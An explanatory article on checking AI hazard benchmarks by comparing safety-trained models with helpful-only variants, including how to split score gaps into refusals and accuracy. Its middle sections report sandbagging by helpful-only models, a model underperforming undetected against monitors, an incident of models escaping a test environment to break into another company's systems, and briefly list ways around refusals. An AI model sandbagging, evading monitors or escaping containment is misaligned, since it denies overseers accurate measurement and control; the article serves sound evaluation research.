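# Using helpful-only and domain-fine-tuned models to test hazard benchmarks

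## What the comparison is and what it can test

A hazard benchmark is a set of questions or tasks meant to indicate how much an AI model could help someone cause serious harm, for example by making a biological weapon or breaking into critical computer systems. Developers and governments use the scores when they decide whether to release a model and how to guard it. One example is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes as evaluating hazardous knowledge in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. It consists of multiple-choice questions, while other benchmarks use practical tasks. The design principles of *ABC-Bench* (2026), a biology benchmark for models that operate software tools, call for tasks that correspond to single steps on a path to harm but reveal as little hazardous information as possible.

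One way to check a hazard benchmark is to give the same questions to several versions of one model, including some that should score higher for reasons known beforehand, and see whether they do. The versions expected to score higher are usually one that no longer refuses harmful requests and one with further training in the hazardous field.

### Why the scores are hard to check

The obvious way to check a test is to compare its scores with the outcome it should predict, as when a university compares entrance exam scores with students' later grades. For a hazard benchmark, this would require a record of real attacks showing which model the attackers used and how much it helped them. Too few attacks have occurred to supply such a record, and nobody can stage more. Cybersecurity is a partial exception, because whole operations take place online. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in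 an internal evaluation had escaped their test environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. But one incident involving one developer's models isn't enough to rank models in general.

Some experiments are more realistic than a quiz, and their results are mixed. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants and models from mid-2025, in which AI had no significant effect on whether people completed a multi-stage procedure. A benchmark could predict the first result well without predicting the second.

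Researchers can also compare benchmarks with each other, on the assumption that two tests of the same thing should rank models similarly. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 capability and safety benchmarks. Rankings from benchmarks presented as measuring the same safety concept often correlated only weakly. The study also notes that few benchmarks, if any, had been validated this way before, so a new benchmark can only be compared with others that may themselves be invalid. Even agreement would be weak evidence of validity, because two benchmarks with the same flaw would also agree. For example, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns that simple statistics such as sequence length may be enough to solve some benchmarks built on genetic sequences.

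### Known-groups validation

Psychologists have long faced this problem because nobody can observe anxiety or intelligence directly. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) explain how to validate a test when no outside criterion is good enough to settle whether it works. They call the unobserved attribute a construct. The tester predicts what scores should look like if the test measures the construct, then checks the actual scores against that prediction. One procedure they describe is to compare the scores of two groups that should differ on the construct.

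Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a scale that Thurstone and Chave devised to measure people's attitude towards the church. Church members ought to have a warmer attitude than people who never attend, and the two groups' scores did differ. Attendance is not the attitude itself, since some people go because their family goes, but similar scores would have cast serious doubt on the scale. The comparison can therefore weaken the case for a test more than it can strengthen it. Cronbach and Meehl expect only a coarse correspondence between scores and groups. They would distrust a near-perfect one, because some churchgoers are lukewarm and some people who never attend are devout.

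The procedure is now called known-groups validation. Strokengine's *Known groups method* defines it as a check on whether a test can distinguish people known to have a trait from people known to lack it. The known-high group is the one that should score higher, judging by evidence other than the test.

The method's main condition is that the tester must establish who belongs to which group without using the test. Thurstone and Chave could find out who went to church without giving anyone a questionnaire. The condition is easy to break by accident. *Rethinking neuropsychological test validity in dementia assessment* (Kwak, 2025) describes how doctors rely on cognitive tests to diagnose dementia, and researchers then validate cognitive tests by how well they identify the diagnosed patients. This is called criterion contamination, and it makes a test look better than it is. Kwak adds that the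 problem remains when the diagnosis rests on a similar test rather than the same one. An evaluator would make the same mistake by choosing the highest-scoring model on WMDP as the known-high group, then validating WMDP by showing that this model scores high. Choosing the model by its score on a near-copy of WMDP would be only slightly better.

Thurstone and Chave had many people in each group, but a comparison of AI model versions may have only one model on each side, so an oddity of one model can be mistaken for a difference between groups. However, two versions of one model share almost everything except what the evaluator altered, whereas churchgoers differ from non-churchgoers in many ways. The comparison therefore resembles another procedure in Cronbach and Meehl, who consider a retest more powerful when the experimenter has deliberately changed something between the two tests.

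### The three kinds of model

A safety-trained model is the version of a model that users receive, which its developer has trained to refuse harmful requests. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) uses "refuse" to mean returning an uninformative response. The refusal may come from the model's training or from a separate classifier that steps in when it detects a sensitive topic.

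A helpful-only variant is a version of the same model that complies with requests the safety-trained model would refuse. Evaluators know it is more willing, because its maker set out to change that, but they have no reason to think it knows more. Psychologists can do something similar by changing the instructions they give a person. Cronbach and Meehl mention studies in which people took a test with the instruction "tell the truth" and again with the instruction "make yourself look good to an employer". The same people's scores changed, which limits how far anyone can read a score as a fact about a person's typical behaviour.

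A domain-fine-tuned variant is a model that has been trained further on material from the hazardous field, such as virology research papers. Evaluators expect it to know more about that field, but further training can fail to teach a model anything, or can teach it little beyond the style of an exam answer. The variant is therefore only a candidate for the known-high group until evidence from outside the benchmark shows that it has learned the material.

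The nearest precedent is coaching pupils for tests. Following the psychometrician Gulliksen, Cronbach and Meehl argue that a test whose scores rise with coaching is a valid measure of intellectual functioning if the coaching also improved how pupils think in school, but a poor one if it improved their test-taking and not their schoolwork. Similarly, a rise in a model's score after training can be evidence for or against a benchmark's validity, depending on what the training changed in the model.

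### Which model ought to score higher

Whether a variant belongs to the known-high group depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. If it is meant to measure how much hazardous information a model holds, the helpful-only variant is not a known-high group. It should score the same as the safety-trained model once the evaluator has accounted for refusals. A remaining difference would suggest either that making the variant changed more than the model's willingness to answer or that the benchmark measures something besides knowledge. If the benchmark is meant to measure how much help a malicious user can get, the helpful-only variant should score higher, with no correction for refusals, because a model that knows the answer but withholds it gives that user very little.

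| What the benchmark claims to measure | Helpful-only variant, against the safety-trained model | Domain-fine-tuned variant that has demonstrably learned |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous knowledge in the model | Same score, once refusals are accounted for | Higher |
| Help available to a malicious user | Higher, if the model knows enough to help | Higher, if it answers |

The condition that the model must know enough matters for small models. A model that knows no chemistry will, without its refusals, answer every question and get most of them wrong, so a benchmark should not rate it as much more helpful than the version that refuses.

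A claim about malicious users should also specify what access they have. Bowen and colleagues list several ways around a model's refusals, including using prompts that trick it into complying, fine-tuning it through services that developers sell, and stealing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). The safety-trained score estimates how much help the model gives someone who types the request and gives up when it refuses. For a user who can get around refusals in any of these ways, the helpful-only score is the better estimate.

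An evaluator has to settle all this before looking at the results. Otherwise they could take equal scores as proof that the benchmark measures knowledge and a gap as proof that it measures help, and no result could count against the benchmark. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, says more generally that authors should state the intended interpretation before they treat a score difference as a difference in ability. It also says that a benchmark unsuitable as a broad label of capability can still be useful because it is sensitive to a meaningful intervention. A good result in a known-groups comparison would show roughly this kind of usefulness.

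The wording of the questions limits which claims the comparison can test. A proxy question is a harmless-looking question about skills that a harmful project would also need. An explicit threat question openly asks for help with such a project. The chemistry part of WMDP consists of about 400 proxy questions, and Bowen and colleagues found that safety-trained models almost never refused them. The helpful-only and safety-trained variants should therefore score the same on questions like these without any correction. This is convenient for testing claims about knowledge but a serious weakness for testing claims about help, because a benchmark cannot show whether a safeguard exists if no model refuses its questions. Explicit threat questions are less suited to claims about knowledge, because refusals lower the safety-trained model's score regardless of its knowledge. Bowen and colleagues used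 both kinds of question in their chemistry experiment.

Results on proxy questions and tasks influence decisions. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, it cited the model's superior performance on "some proxy CBRN tasks" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) and acknowledged in the same document that evaluations of dangerous capabilities are "inherently challenging". Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* asks whether the evaluations supported that decision.

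### The terms, and what developers have published

Developers began testing models without refusals before they had agreed on a name for them, and they may still not have agreed. For the Claude 3 family, announced in March 2024, Anthropic ran its CBRN evaluations on what it called a "low-refusal" version (*Claude 3 Model Card*, 2024). Bowen and colleagues complain that the company never defined the term, so outsiders cannot tell how often such a version still refuses. OpenAI's system card for o1, from late 2024, used the terms "pre-mitigation" and "post-mitigation", where a mitigation is any measure against misuse. Meta described some of its cybersecurity tests as "without guardrails", although the models still refused requests.

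"Pre-mitigation" suggests an earlier stage of the same model, before the developer added safeguards. Bowen and colleagues use the term but point out that this stage may never have existed, because a developer can train a model to be useful and to refuse at the same time. In that case, the developer has to make a "helpful-only" model specially for the evaluation. "Helpful-only" is the safer term because it describes what the model does without implying how it was made. The differences matter for known-groups validation because nobody has established which group a "low-refusal" version with an unknown refusal rate belongs to. Bowen and colleagues propose as a minimum standard that the model should comply fully with every request it is capable of assisting with.

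They argue more broadly that developers should publish scores both with and without mitigations, because either score alone can mislead. A model that refuses everything may look safe until somebody finds a way past the refusals. A model without dangerous knowledge may be safe to release for now, but if it complies with dangerous requests, its developer has learned that the safeguards will not hold for a more capable successor. Under their proposal, a model that has dangerous knowledge but refuses reliably could be considered for access through a controlled service, but not for release of its weights. If its refusals are weak, it would need stronger safeguards before any deployment.

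One objection is that a developer needs only one good argument for safety, either that the model cannot help or that it will not, and can stop testing once it has one. Bowen and colleagues reply that evaluations should also help developers plan for later models and for safeguards that fail. They accept that capability tests may underestimate what a model can do, so they would treat the scores as lower bounds. They also accept that a helpful-only version is a security risk for the company that makes it, and would restrict access to manage that risk.

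Their survey of what developers published dates from early 2025. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a summary from July 2025, extended it to some newer models.

| Developer and models | Results without mitigations | Results with mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | Yes, in detail | Yes, in detail |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | Yes, on "low-refusal" versions, by whether the model crossed a threshold | No |
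| Google, Gemini 1.5 | No | Yes, without specific refusal rates |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 (CBRN) | One sentence reporting no "meaningful uplift", with no word on which version Meta tested | See left |
| Alibaba, Qwen-2.5 | No | Basic tests only |
| DeepSeek, R1 | No | No |

These are old models by now, and the table is no guide to what the same companies disclose about their successors.

Bowen and colleagues assume the benchmark is sound and use the pair of scores to judge a model and its safeguards, whereas known-groups validation takes the difference between the models as given and uses the scores to judge the benchmark. The same pair of scores cannot be used for both, so a developer who wants to rely on a benchmark needs reasons to trust it that do not come from the model under review. Outside evaluators also have difficulty getting the variants. In the early 2025 survey, bodies such as the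 research organisation METR and the UK's AI Safety Institute had mostly tested models with their mitigations in place, possibly because companies gave them nothing else. Evaluators without access can make their own helpful-only variants from models with public weights, as Bowen and colleagues did with Meta's Llama 3.

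## Preparing a helpful-only variant and checking that only refusals changed

The refusal gap is the helpful-only variant's score minus the safety-trained model's score on the same questions. It measures the effect of refusals only if the two models are otherwise identical, which they often aren't. Some helpful-only variants still refuse, some have lost ability along with their refusals, and some give worse answers on purpose. Evaluators therefore need to know where a variant came from and test it before comparing scores on the hazard benchmark.

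### Where a variant can come from

A commercial model usually has more than one safeguard, and removing one leaves the others in place. OpenAI protects GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, with refusals trained into the model, classifiers that run alongside it, and offline detection of misuse. Instructions can add another safeguard. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on the company's website than through its programming interface. The website uses a system prompt (text the company puts ahead of the conversation) that contains safety instructions.

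The usual sources of a variant differ in which of these layers they take away.

| Source of the variant | Trained refusals | Outside filters | What the evaluator may not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own helpful-only checkpoint | Mostly gone, but some models keep a number of them | On, unless the developer switches them off | How the developer made it, and from which stage of training |
| Released model with filters off | All still there | Off | Which safeguards the developer counts as filters |
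| Untuned base model | Nobody added any deliberately, but it may refuse anyway | None | What its training text contained |
| Publicly shared uncensored version | Mostly gone | None, if the evaluator runs it | What else its maker changed |

A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved at one point in its training. If the weights are private, only the developer can make a helpful-only version from the same checkpoint that it releases, so the developer's version is the best choice where evaluators can get it. Bowen and colleagues recommend that companies give government agencies access to such models for independent evaluation. When Anthropic tested Opus 5 on running influence campaigns, the fully trained model refused, and the helpful-only version fell well short of what an autonomous operation would need. The refusals alone would not have shown whether the model could do the work.

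Switching off a model's outside filters is easier than preparing a helpful-only variant, but the model keeps its safety training, so comparing it with the public service measures what the filters do. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, ran its capability tests of Astra with the production classifiers off. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that several of the resulting scores come from the ordinary pre-release checkpoint and leave out the questions it refused, which shows that turning off the classifiers did not stop the refusals.

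An evaluator can't tell from a product's name which layers of safeguards are missing. For example, Anthropic released one model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5 has added safeguards that block work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted. Before using the two to measure a refusal gap, an evaluator would have to find out whether the lifted safeguards include the refusals trained into the model.

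Base models can refuse harmful requests even though they have learned only to predict text and have had no training as assistants. *Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) tested three small base models from the Qwen, Gemma and LLaMA families on 100 harmful instructions. On average, the base models refused 48% of them, compared with 90% for the chat versions. Both kinds refused about 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were responding to the harmful content rather than failing at random.

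One possible reason base models refuse harmful requests is that recent training text contains refusals by earlier chatbots, or that developers filtered it for safety. This can't be the whole explanation, because LLaMA 1 learned almost entirely from text that predates ChatGPT and still refused about half of the harmful requests. The exact rates deserve little weight, because Kissane and colleagues counted refusals by looking for stock opening phrases, which misses some, and they warn that small changes to a prompt can change a base model's output considerably. A commenter on their post later reported that Pythia, an older research model, refused 13% of harmful requests under a bare prompt and all of them under a prompt that described a polite assistant. Many of those refusals were statements that it didn't understand or couldn't help.

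Another reason base models are a poor substitute is that they follow instructions badly. A base model may score low only because it continued the text of the question instead of answering it. Teaching a base model to follow instructions doesn't reliably produce a helpful-only variant either. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* (2026), a study from the MATS and Anthropic Fellows research programmes, trained some base models on harmless mathematics conversations. The models then followed instructions on other topics, but some often refused harmful requests.

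Evaluators who have no agreement with a developer can use uncensored versions of models with public weights. The people who make these versions often say little about the training, so evaluators can't rule out changes to the model's knowledge or style. Evaluators who make their own variant from public weights know how it was trained, but they still have to check whether the training changed anything besides refusals.

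### Checks before the comparison

An evaluator should test for remaining refusals first, because a variant that fails this test is unsuitable however good it is otherwise. The evaluator should use explicit threat questions from the same field as the benchmark, because even safety-trained models answer most proxy questions. The safety-trained model should receive the same threat questions, to confirm that they provoke refusals.

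The evaluator also needs a written rule for what counts as a refusal. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) tells its automated grader to count a response as a refusal if it withholds the harmful content, even if it adds warnings or offers a safe alternative. A response that voices concern and then supplies the content counts as compliance. The grader must also give a quotation or a short reason, which lets a person check the verdict. One weakness here is that the rule counts an answer as compliance even when it contains only some of the harmful details. A variant could therefore pass while regularly leaving things out, which falls short of the full compliance that Bowen and colleagues ask for. It is better to count partial answers separately.

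The second check uses benchmarks unrelated to the hazard, such as mathematics, coding and general science, which neither model should refuse to answer. The two models' scores should differ by no more than the variation between repeated runs. If the variant does worse, removing the refusals probably reduced its ability. If it does better, its training taught it something, perhaps only how to format an answer. Some of these tests should cover harmless parts of the hazardous field, since a variant might get worse at biology but not at mathematics.

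Published pairs of scores show that small differences are hard to interpret. OpenAI gave both versions of Astra several prediction tasks based on unpublished laboratory data.

| Task | Released model | Helpful-only model |
|---|---|---|
| How mutations change the function of a human protein (higher is better) | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Which coronaviruses enter which animals' cells (higher is better) | 0.42 | 0.45 |
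| Which mutations appear as bacterial viruses evolve (lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 |

The helpful-only model did slightly worse on the first task and slightly better on the other two. Refusals can't explain the worse score, since the helpful-only model is the more willing of the two. It may have lost some ability, or the difference may be noise, and we can't tell which from one pair of scores. For the first task, OpenAI's results table gives the higher of the two scores. This is reasonable for estimating the most the model can do, but anyone checking a benchmark needs both. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) mentions in a footnote that the version of OpenAI's older o1 with mitigations also outscored the version without them on two chemical and biological tests.

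The third check covers open-ended answers, because a model can have normal multiple-choice scores and still write poor answers. Graders can compare the two models' answers to harmless questions without knowing which model wrote which, and look for missing steps, incoherence or odd advice. Odd advice is a real possibility. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that OpenAI's helpful-only GPT-4o had a misalignment score of 7% before any further training, and attributes this to the helpful-only training. Further training on some harmless datasets raised misalignment to as much as three times the original level. An evaluator who plans to fine-tune a helpful-only model on domain data should therefore repeat this check after the fine-tuning.

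Fourth, the evaluator should look for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. A sandbagging model answers the question but does worse than it could, so counting refusals won't detect it. *Propensities Please* (2026) tests for this without needing to know the model's true ability. The model answers harmless questions, then answers the same questions under a note that presents them as part of a dangerous-capability evaluation. Because the questions are the same, any drop in score is due to the note. In that experiment, the model was instructed to underperform covertly on such evaluations. An evaluator checking a variant would leave those instructions out and see whether the note alone lowers the score.

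The labelled condition includes only questions that the model got right in the plain condition. Some of those correct answers were lucky, so the model would miss a few on a second attempt even without the note. The right comparison for the labelled run is a second plain run on the same questions.

Developers also look for sandbagging by reading what models write. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's description of one such check. Anthropic sampled 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability evaluations and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade each for refusal, deliberate inaccuracy and low helpfulness. The transcripts came from four snapshots of Opus 4.6, only one of them helpful-only, so a problem confined to that snapshot could be hard to notice in the combined results. Reading transcripts also works only if the model leaves some sign of what it is doing. OpenAI found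 that Astra could underperform undetected in adversarial tests of the company's monitors.

A variant can pass the refusal check and still sandbag, or deliberately underperform. Taylor, Black and colleagues trained sandbagging models to comply with harmful requests (*Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, 2025). Refusals fell almost to zero, but the models still sandbagged, and their scores on most other tasks got worse.

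The last check is that both models come from the same checkpoint and have the same prompts, tools, number of attempts and reasoning budget (the amount of text a model may produce while working towards an answer). CSIS notes that performance varies substantially with prompts, tools, time, the software that runs the model and the skill of the user. Safeguard settings also affect results. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8 was somewhat more capable than Opus 4.7 on most of its cybersecurity tests without safeguards, but only comparable with them. An evaluator who compared the two models under mixed safeguard settings could get either result.

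In SecureBio's results, Astra's helpful-only checkpoint reached 83% of the published performance on a test of reproducing published biological AI models, and Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached 69%. The system card doesn't say there whether Sol was also helpful-only. If it wasn't, refusals may account for some of the 14-point difference. On another test, the card compares helpful-only versions of both models, which scored 0.728 and 0.726.

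### What existing helpful-only models get wrong

*(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* tested five existing models. Three were Anthropic's helpful-only versions of Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The other two were Jinx, an uncensored version of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, and an uncensored version of Qwen3.5-35B. Between them, the five models failed in most of the ways that the checks above test for.

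The helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 often refused harmful requests on StrongREJECT, a standard set of such requests, and on several other evaluations. Opus 4.5 did so to a lesser extent. Sonnet 4.5 and Jinx also tended to disown their harmful answers when the user asked about them afterwards. This could matter for hazard benchmarks that use long tasks, because a variant that complies at first may refuse partway through. Evaluators who use such tasks should check for refusals in later turns as well as in the first reply.

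To test for sandbagging, the researchers gave the models simple arithmetic along with information suggesting that a high score would interfere with a goal in their instructions. The helpful-only Opus 4.5 underperformed much more often than the ordinary version. The other helpful-only models underperformed about as often as their ordinary counterparts, or less often. The models' written reasoning suggests that Opus 4.5 differed because the ordinary version often recognised the setup as a test and rejected it, whereas the helpful-only version put the assigned goal ahead of accuracy.

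That result is a reason for caution about helpful-only models in general, but it doesn't prove that the helpful-only Opus 4.5 would sandbag on a hazard benchmark, because most benchmarks don't give the model a goal that a high score would threaten. The arithmetic test shows that a variant can be more prone to underperform than the model it is supposed to match, so an evaluator can't assume that the two models share the same tendency.

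Jinx, the uncensored Qwen3.5 and the helpful-only Sonnet 4 were also misaligned to some degree. Jinx was the worst, and sometimes suggested dangerous or criminal actions in response to ordinary questions. Sonnet 4 lapsed much less often, mostly by saying it wanted fewer restrictions. Most of the models supported users who expressed delusions. Training them not to refuse may also have taught them not to disagree. If a benchmark question requires the model to point out a mistake in the user's plan, a variant like this could lose marks by agreeing with the plan.

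Most of the models also still helped with harmful requests when their system prompt told them to refuse, although they obeyed other system prompts. The researchers suggest that such a model may comply more because its refusal mechanism is broken than because it is following instructions. This hardly matters for measuring hazardous knowledge, but an evaluator couldn't use the variant to test whether a protective system prompt works.

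Alibaba trains its Qwen models not to answer questions on subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. The uncensored Qwen3.5 no longer refused those questions, but it often gave extremely pro-government answers. If a variant similarly stopped refusing questions on a hazard benchmark without becoming more informative, it would attempt more questions but gain few points, and the evaluator might wrongly conclude that the underlying model knew little.

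Any further training might have had these effects, not just helpful-only training. The researchers therefore trained their own versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models to comply with harmful requests, and saw many of the same failures. In control runs, they replaced the alignment-related training data with the same amount of harmless data. The resulting models still rarely complied with harmful requests and showed no egregious misalignment, which is good evidence that the content of the training caused the changes. These controls tested misalignment and compliance, so an evaluator who wants to know whether further training affects benchmark scores still needs to run a matched control on the benchmark.

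The researchers then tried to repair the problems with character training. They wrote a description of a coherent helpful-only character and trained models on conversations about it. They also trained some versions on synthetic documents based on the description. Most results improved. The models became less misaligned, regretted their answers less often, and obeyed system prompts that asked for refusals more reliably, while still complying with most harmful requests. The Qwen versions also censored less. However, the models often still went along with delusions, and they had more problems when they answered without first reasoning in writing.

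The helpful-only versions trained on synthetic documents sandbagged significantly more than both the ordinary models and the other helpful-only versions. They sometimes did so even when their instructions gave them no goal to protect, and their reasoning then included an invented one, such as getting deployed. These versions were also the most consistent in character and rarely expressed regret about complying, so an evaluator who chose a variant by how willingly it complied could easily pick one of those most likely to sandbag.

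### Which way each failure moves the refusal gap

Suppose a benchmark has 100 explicit threat questions. The safety-trained model refuses 60 of them and answers 30 of the other 40 correctly, so it scores 30%. If the refused questions are as hard as the rest, a variant with the same knowledge and no refusals would score 75%, so the true refusal gap is 45 points.

| What happens | Safety-trained score | Helpful-only score | Refusal gap |
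|---|---|---|---|
| Only the refusals change | 30 | 75 | 45 |
| The variant still refuses 20 questions | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| The variant has lost ability and gets 65% right | 30 | 65 | 35 |
| The variant sandbags and gets 50% right | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| The safety-trained model sandbags and gets 50% of its answers right | 20 | 75 | 55 |
| The variant learned hazardous facts in training and gets 85% right | 30 | 85 | 55 |
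| A filter blocks half of the safety-trained model's answers, and the variant has no filter | 15 | 75 | 60 |

Anything that lowers the helpful-only variant's score makes the gap between its score and the safety-trained model's too small. If the benchmark is meant to measure the help available to a malicious user, the evaluator may then wrongly conclude that the benchmark can't detect a difference in willingness. The gap becomes too large if something other than refusal lowers only the safety-trained model's score, or if the variant gained knowledge as well as willingness. Training a model to comply could add knowledge if the example answers contain accurate information from the hazardous field. Giving the variant extra tools or reasoning time also widens the gap, while using an earlier, weaker checkpoint for the variant narrows it.

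Sandbagging distorts the gap even when both models do it equally. If both got only 50% of their answers right, their scores would be 20 and 50. The gap would fall to 30 points because the variant answers more questions and so loses more marks.

Leftover refusals distort the results less when the benchmark is meant to measure knowledge, because the evaluator corrects for them. They can still bias the results if the variant refuses mainly the hardest questions. The correction does not account for lost ability or sandbagging, so both count unfairly against the benchmark.

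Errors in opposite directions can also cancel. A variant that refused 12 questions and got 85% of the rest right would score 74.8%, almost the same as a perfect variant. A plausible gap is therefore no evidence that the variant is sound, so the evaluator needs the result of each check separately.

### What to report about the variant

McCaslin and colleagues propose a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations that covers much of what a reader needs. At a minimum, a developer must state which versions it tested, whether any was identical to the released model, and which safeguards were active in each evaluation. It must also describe the prompts, sampling methods and tools. A developer that tested only earlier or alternative versions earns full credit only if it estimates how those versions differ in ability from the released model.

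The standard is for reports that judge a model, and it doesn't require the checks that a refusal gap depends on. It asks for the number of refused questions only where refusals affected the results. A report that uses a helpful-only variant to validate a benchmark should state at least the following:

- who made the variant, from which checkpoint, and in general terms how it differs from the released model
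- which trained refusals, filters and safety instructions remained active for each model
- how many explicit threat questions each model refused, fully or in part, and the rule that the graders used
- both models' scores on unrelated benchmarks, with the variation between runs
- how graders compared the open-ended answers, and what they found
- how the evaluator tested each model for sandbagging, with the results
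- any difference in prompts, tools, number of attempts or reasoning budget
- both models' scores on the hazard benchmark, even where the variant did worse

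## Splitting a score gap into refusals and accuracy

A helpful-only variant can outscore the safety-trained model by answering more questions or by getting a larger share of its answers right. The total score mixes the two effects, but an evaluator can separate them by recording which questions each model refused.

### Attempts, accuracy and credit for refusals

The score on any set of right-or-wrong questions follows a simple identity:

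S = a·p + (1 − a)·g

S is the score, and a is the attempt rate, the share of questions the model doesn't refuse. Accuracy when attempted, p, is the share of attempted questions it gets right, and g is the average credit for a refused question. If the benchmark marks refusals wrong, g is zero and the score is a times p. If the evaluator replaces each refusal with a random choice among k options, g is about 1/k, or 0.25 for four options.

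Refusals can change a score a great deal. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) asked Fable 5 1,273 questions, once each, from MedQA, a benchmark in the style of US medical licensing exams. Fable 5 refused 222 of them, so its attempt rate was 82.6%, and it got 96.6% of the rest right. Its score was the product of these two rates, 79.7%. Three other models refused almost nothing and scored between 94.3% and 96.0%. From the raw scores alone, Fable 5 would seem to know less medicine than two older Claude models. Multiplying the two rates gives the score only because both come from the same questions, so the method doesn't work with accuracy from one benchmark and compliance from another.

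In an invented benchmark of 200 four-option questions, the safety-trained model attempts 120 and gets 66 right, so its attempt rate a is 60% and its accuracy on attempted questions p is 55%. The helpful-only variant attempts 196 and gets 98 right, so a is 98% and p is 50%. The refusal gap depends heavily on how the benchmark counts refusals.

| Scoring rule | Safety-trained | Helpful-only | Refusal gap |
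|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals are wrong (g = 0) | 33% | 49% | +16 points |
| A random option replaces each refusal (g = 0.25) | 43% | 49.5% | +6.5 points |
| Refusals drop out of the total | 55% | 50% | −5 points |

Giving credit for refusals helps whichever model refuses more. If each refusal gets g of a mark, the gap at these attempt rates is 16 − 38g points, which reaches zero when g is about 0.42. If the questions had only two options, replacing refusals with random guesses would make g 0.5 and put the variant 3 points behind. Dropping refusals from the total is the same as setting g to each model's own p, its accuracy on the questions it attempted, which assumes it would have done equally well on the questions it refused.

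Published evaluations score refusals differently. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese medical licensing exams, counts refusals as wrong so that every model has the same denominator and none can raise its accuracy by skipping difficult items. It also includes a check that forces models to guess. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) excludes refused runs from its pass rates. Okonkwo and colleagues report scores both ways.

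A benchmark of the help available to a malicious user should set g to zero, but no fixed value of g is right for a benchmark of knowledge. Marking refusals wrong assumes the model doesn't know the answer to any question it refuses, and dropping them assumes the refused questions are typical.

According to Anthropic's documentation, requests that trigger Fable 5's safeguards are passed to Claude Opus 4.8. If this happened during a benchmark, g would be Opus 4.8's accuracy on the refused questions, and the score would combine results from both models. Okonkwo and colleagues checked and found that the programming interface listed Fable 5 as the responding model for all 1,945 refusals they logged. They treat that field as a best-effort signal, not a confirmed record.

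### Kitagawa's decomposition

In 1955, Evelyn Kitagawa published a method for breaking a difference between two rates into components. Demographers use it to measure, for example, how much of the difference between two populations' death rates comes from their different age distributions, and how much from different death rates among people of the same age. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) gives the formula, which multiplies each difference in composition by the average of the two groups' rates, and each difference in rates by the average of their compositions.

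For a benchmark, the questions take the place of people, and attempted and refused questions take the place of age groups. If refusals earn nothing, the two components are:

- Attempts: (a₂ − a₁) × (p₁ + p₂)/2
- Accuracy: (p₂ − p₁) × (a₁ + a₂)/2

The subscript 1 stands for the safety-trained model and 2 for the helpful-only variant. In the example, the attempts component is 0.38 × 0.525, or about +20 points, and the accuracy component is −0.05 × 0.79, or about −4 points. The two add up to the 16-point gap.

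The decomposition uses averages because the split would otherwise depend on which model the evaluator starts from. Weighting the extra attempts by the safety-trained model's accuracy gives +20.9 points for attempts and −4.9 for accuracy. Weighting them by the variant's accuracy gives +19 and −3. Kitagawa's three-component version reports the interaction between attempts and accuracy separately. With the safety-trained model as the starting point, it gives +20.9 for attempts, −3 for accuracy and −1.9 for the interaction. The choice makes little difference here, but it would matter more if the two models differed greatly in both attempts and accuracy.

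If refusals earn the same credit g for both models, the evaluator subtracts g from the average accuracy in the attempts component. This changes only the part of the gap that comes from refusals. For example, scoring refusals as random guesses among four options (g = 0.25) reduces the attempts component from about +20 to about +10.5 points and leaves the accuracy component at −4.

Oaxaca and Sierminska point out that the method needs only the proportions, not individual records. An outsider can apply it to any report that gives both models' attempt rates and accuracies, even if the questions are secret. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* extends the approach to rates that are the product of several factors. An evaluator of long practical tasks could use this to add a third factor, such as the share of runs that finish without a technical fault.

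### Comparing the same questions

The −4 points for accuracy may reflect a loss of ability, which would be a reason to reject the variant, or they may come from the additional questions it attempts. Accuracy falls from 55% to 50%, but p₁ covers 120 questions and p₂ covers 196. To find out which explanation is right, the evaluator has to compare the models question by question. Suppose the variant attempts all 120 questions that the safety-trained model attempts, plus 76 that the safety-trained model refuses. Two quite different sets of results fit the same totals.

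| Questions | Safety-trained, correct | Variant that lost nothing, correct | Variant that lost ability, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 that both models attempt | 66 | 66 | 58 |
| 76 that only the variant attempts | Refused | 32 | 40 |
| 4 that both models refuse | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Total correct | 66 | 98 | 98 |

Kitagawa's formula gives +20 and −4 in both cases, because both variants have the same attempt rate and overall accuracy. This fairly describes what happened to the variant that lost ability, which gained 40 correct answers on new questions (20 points) and lost 8 on the old ones (4 points).

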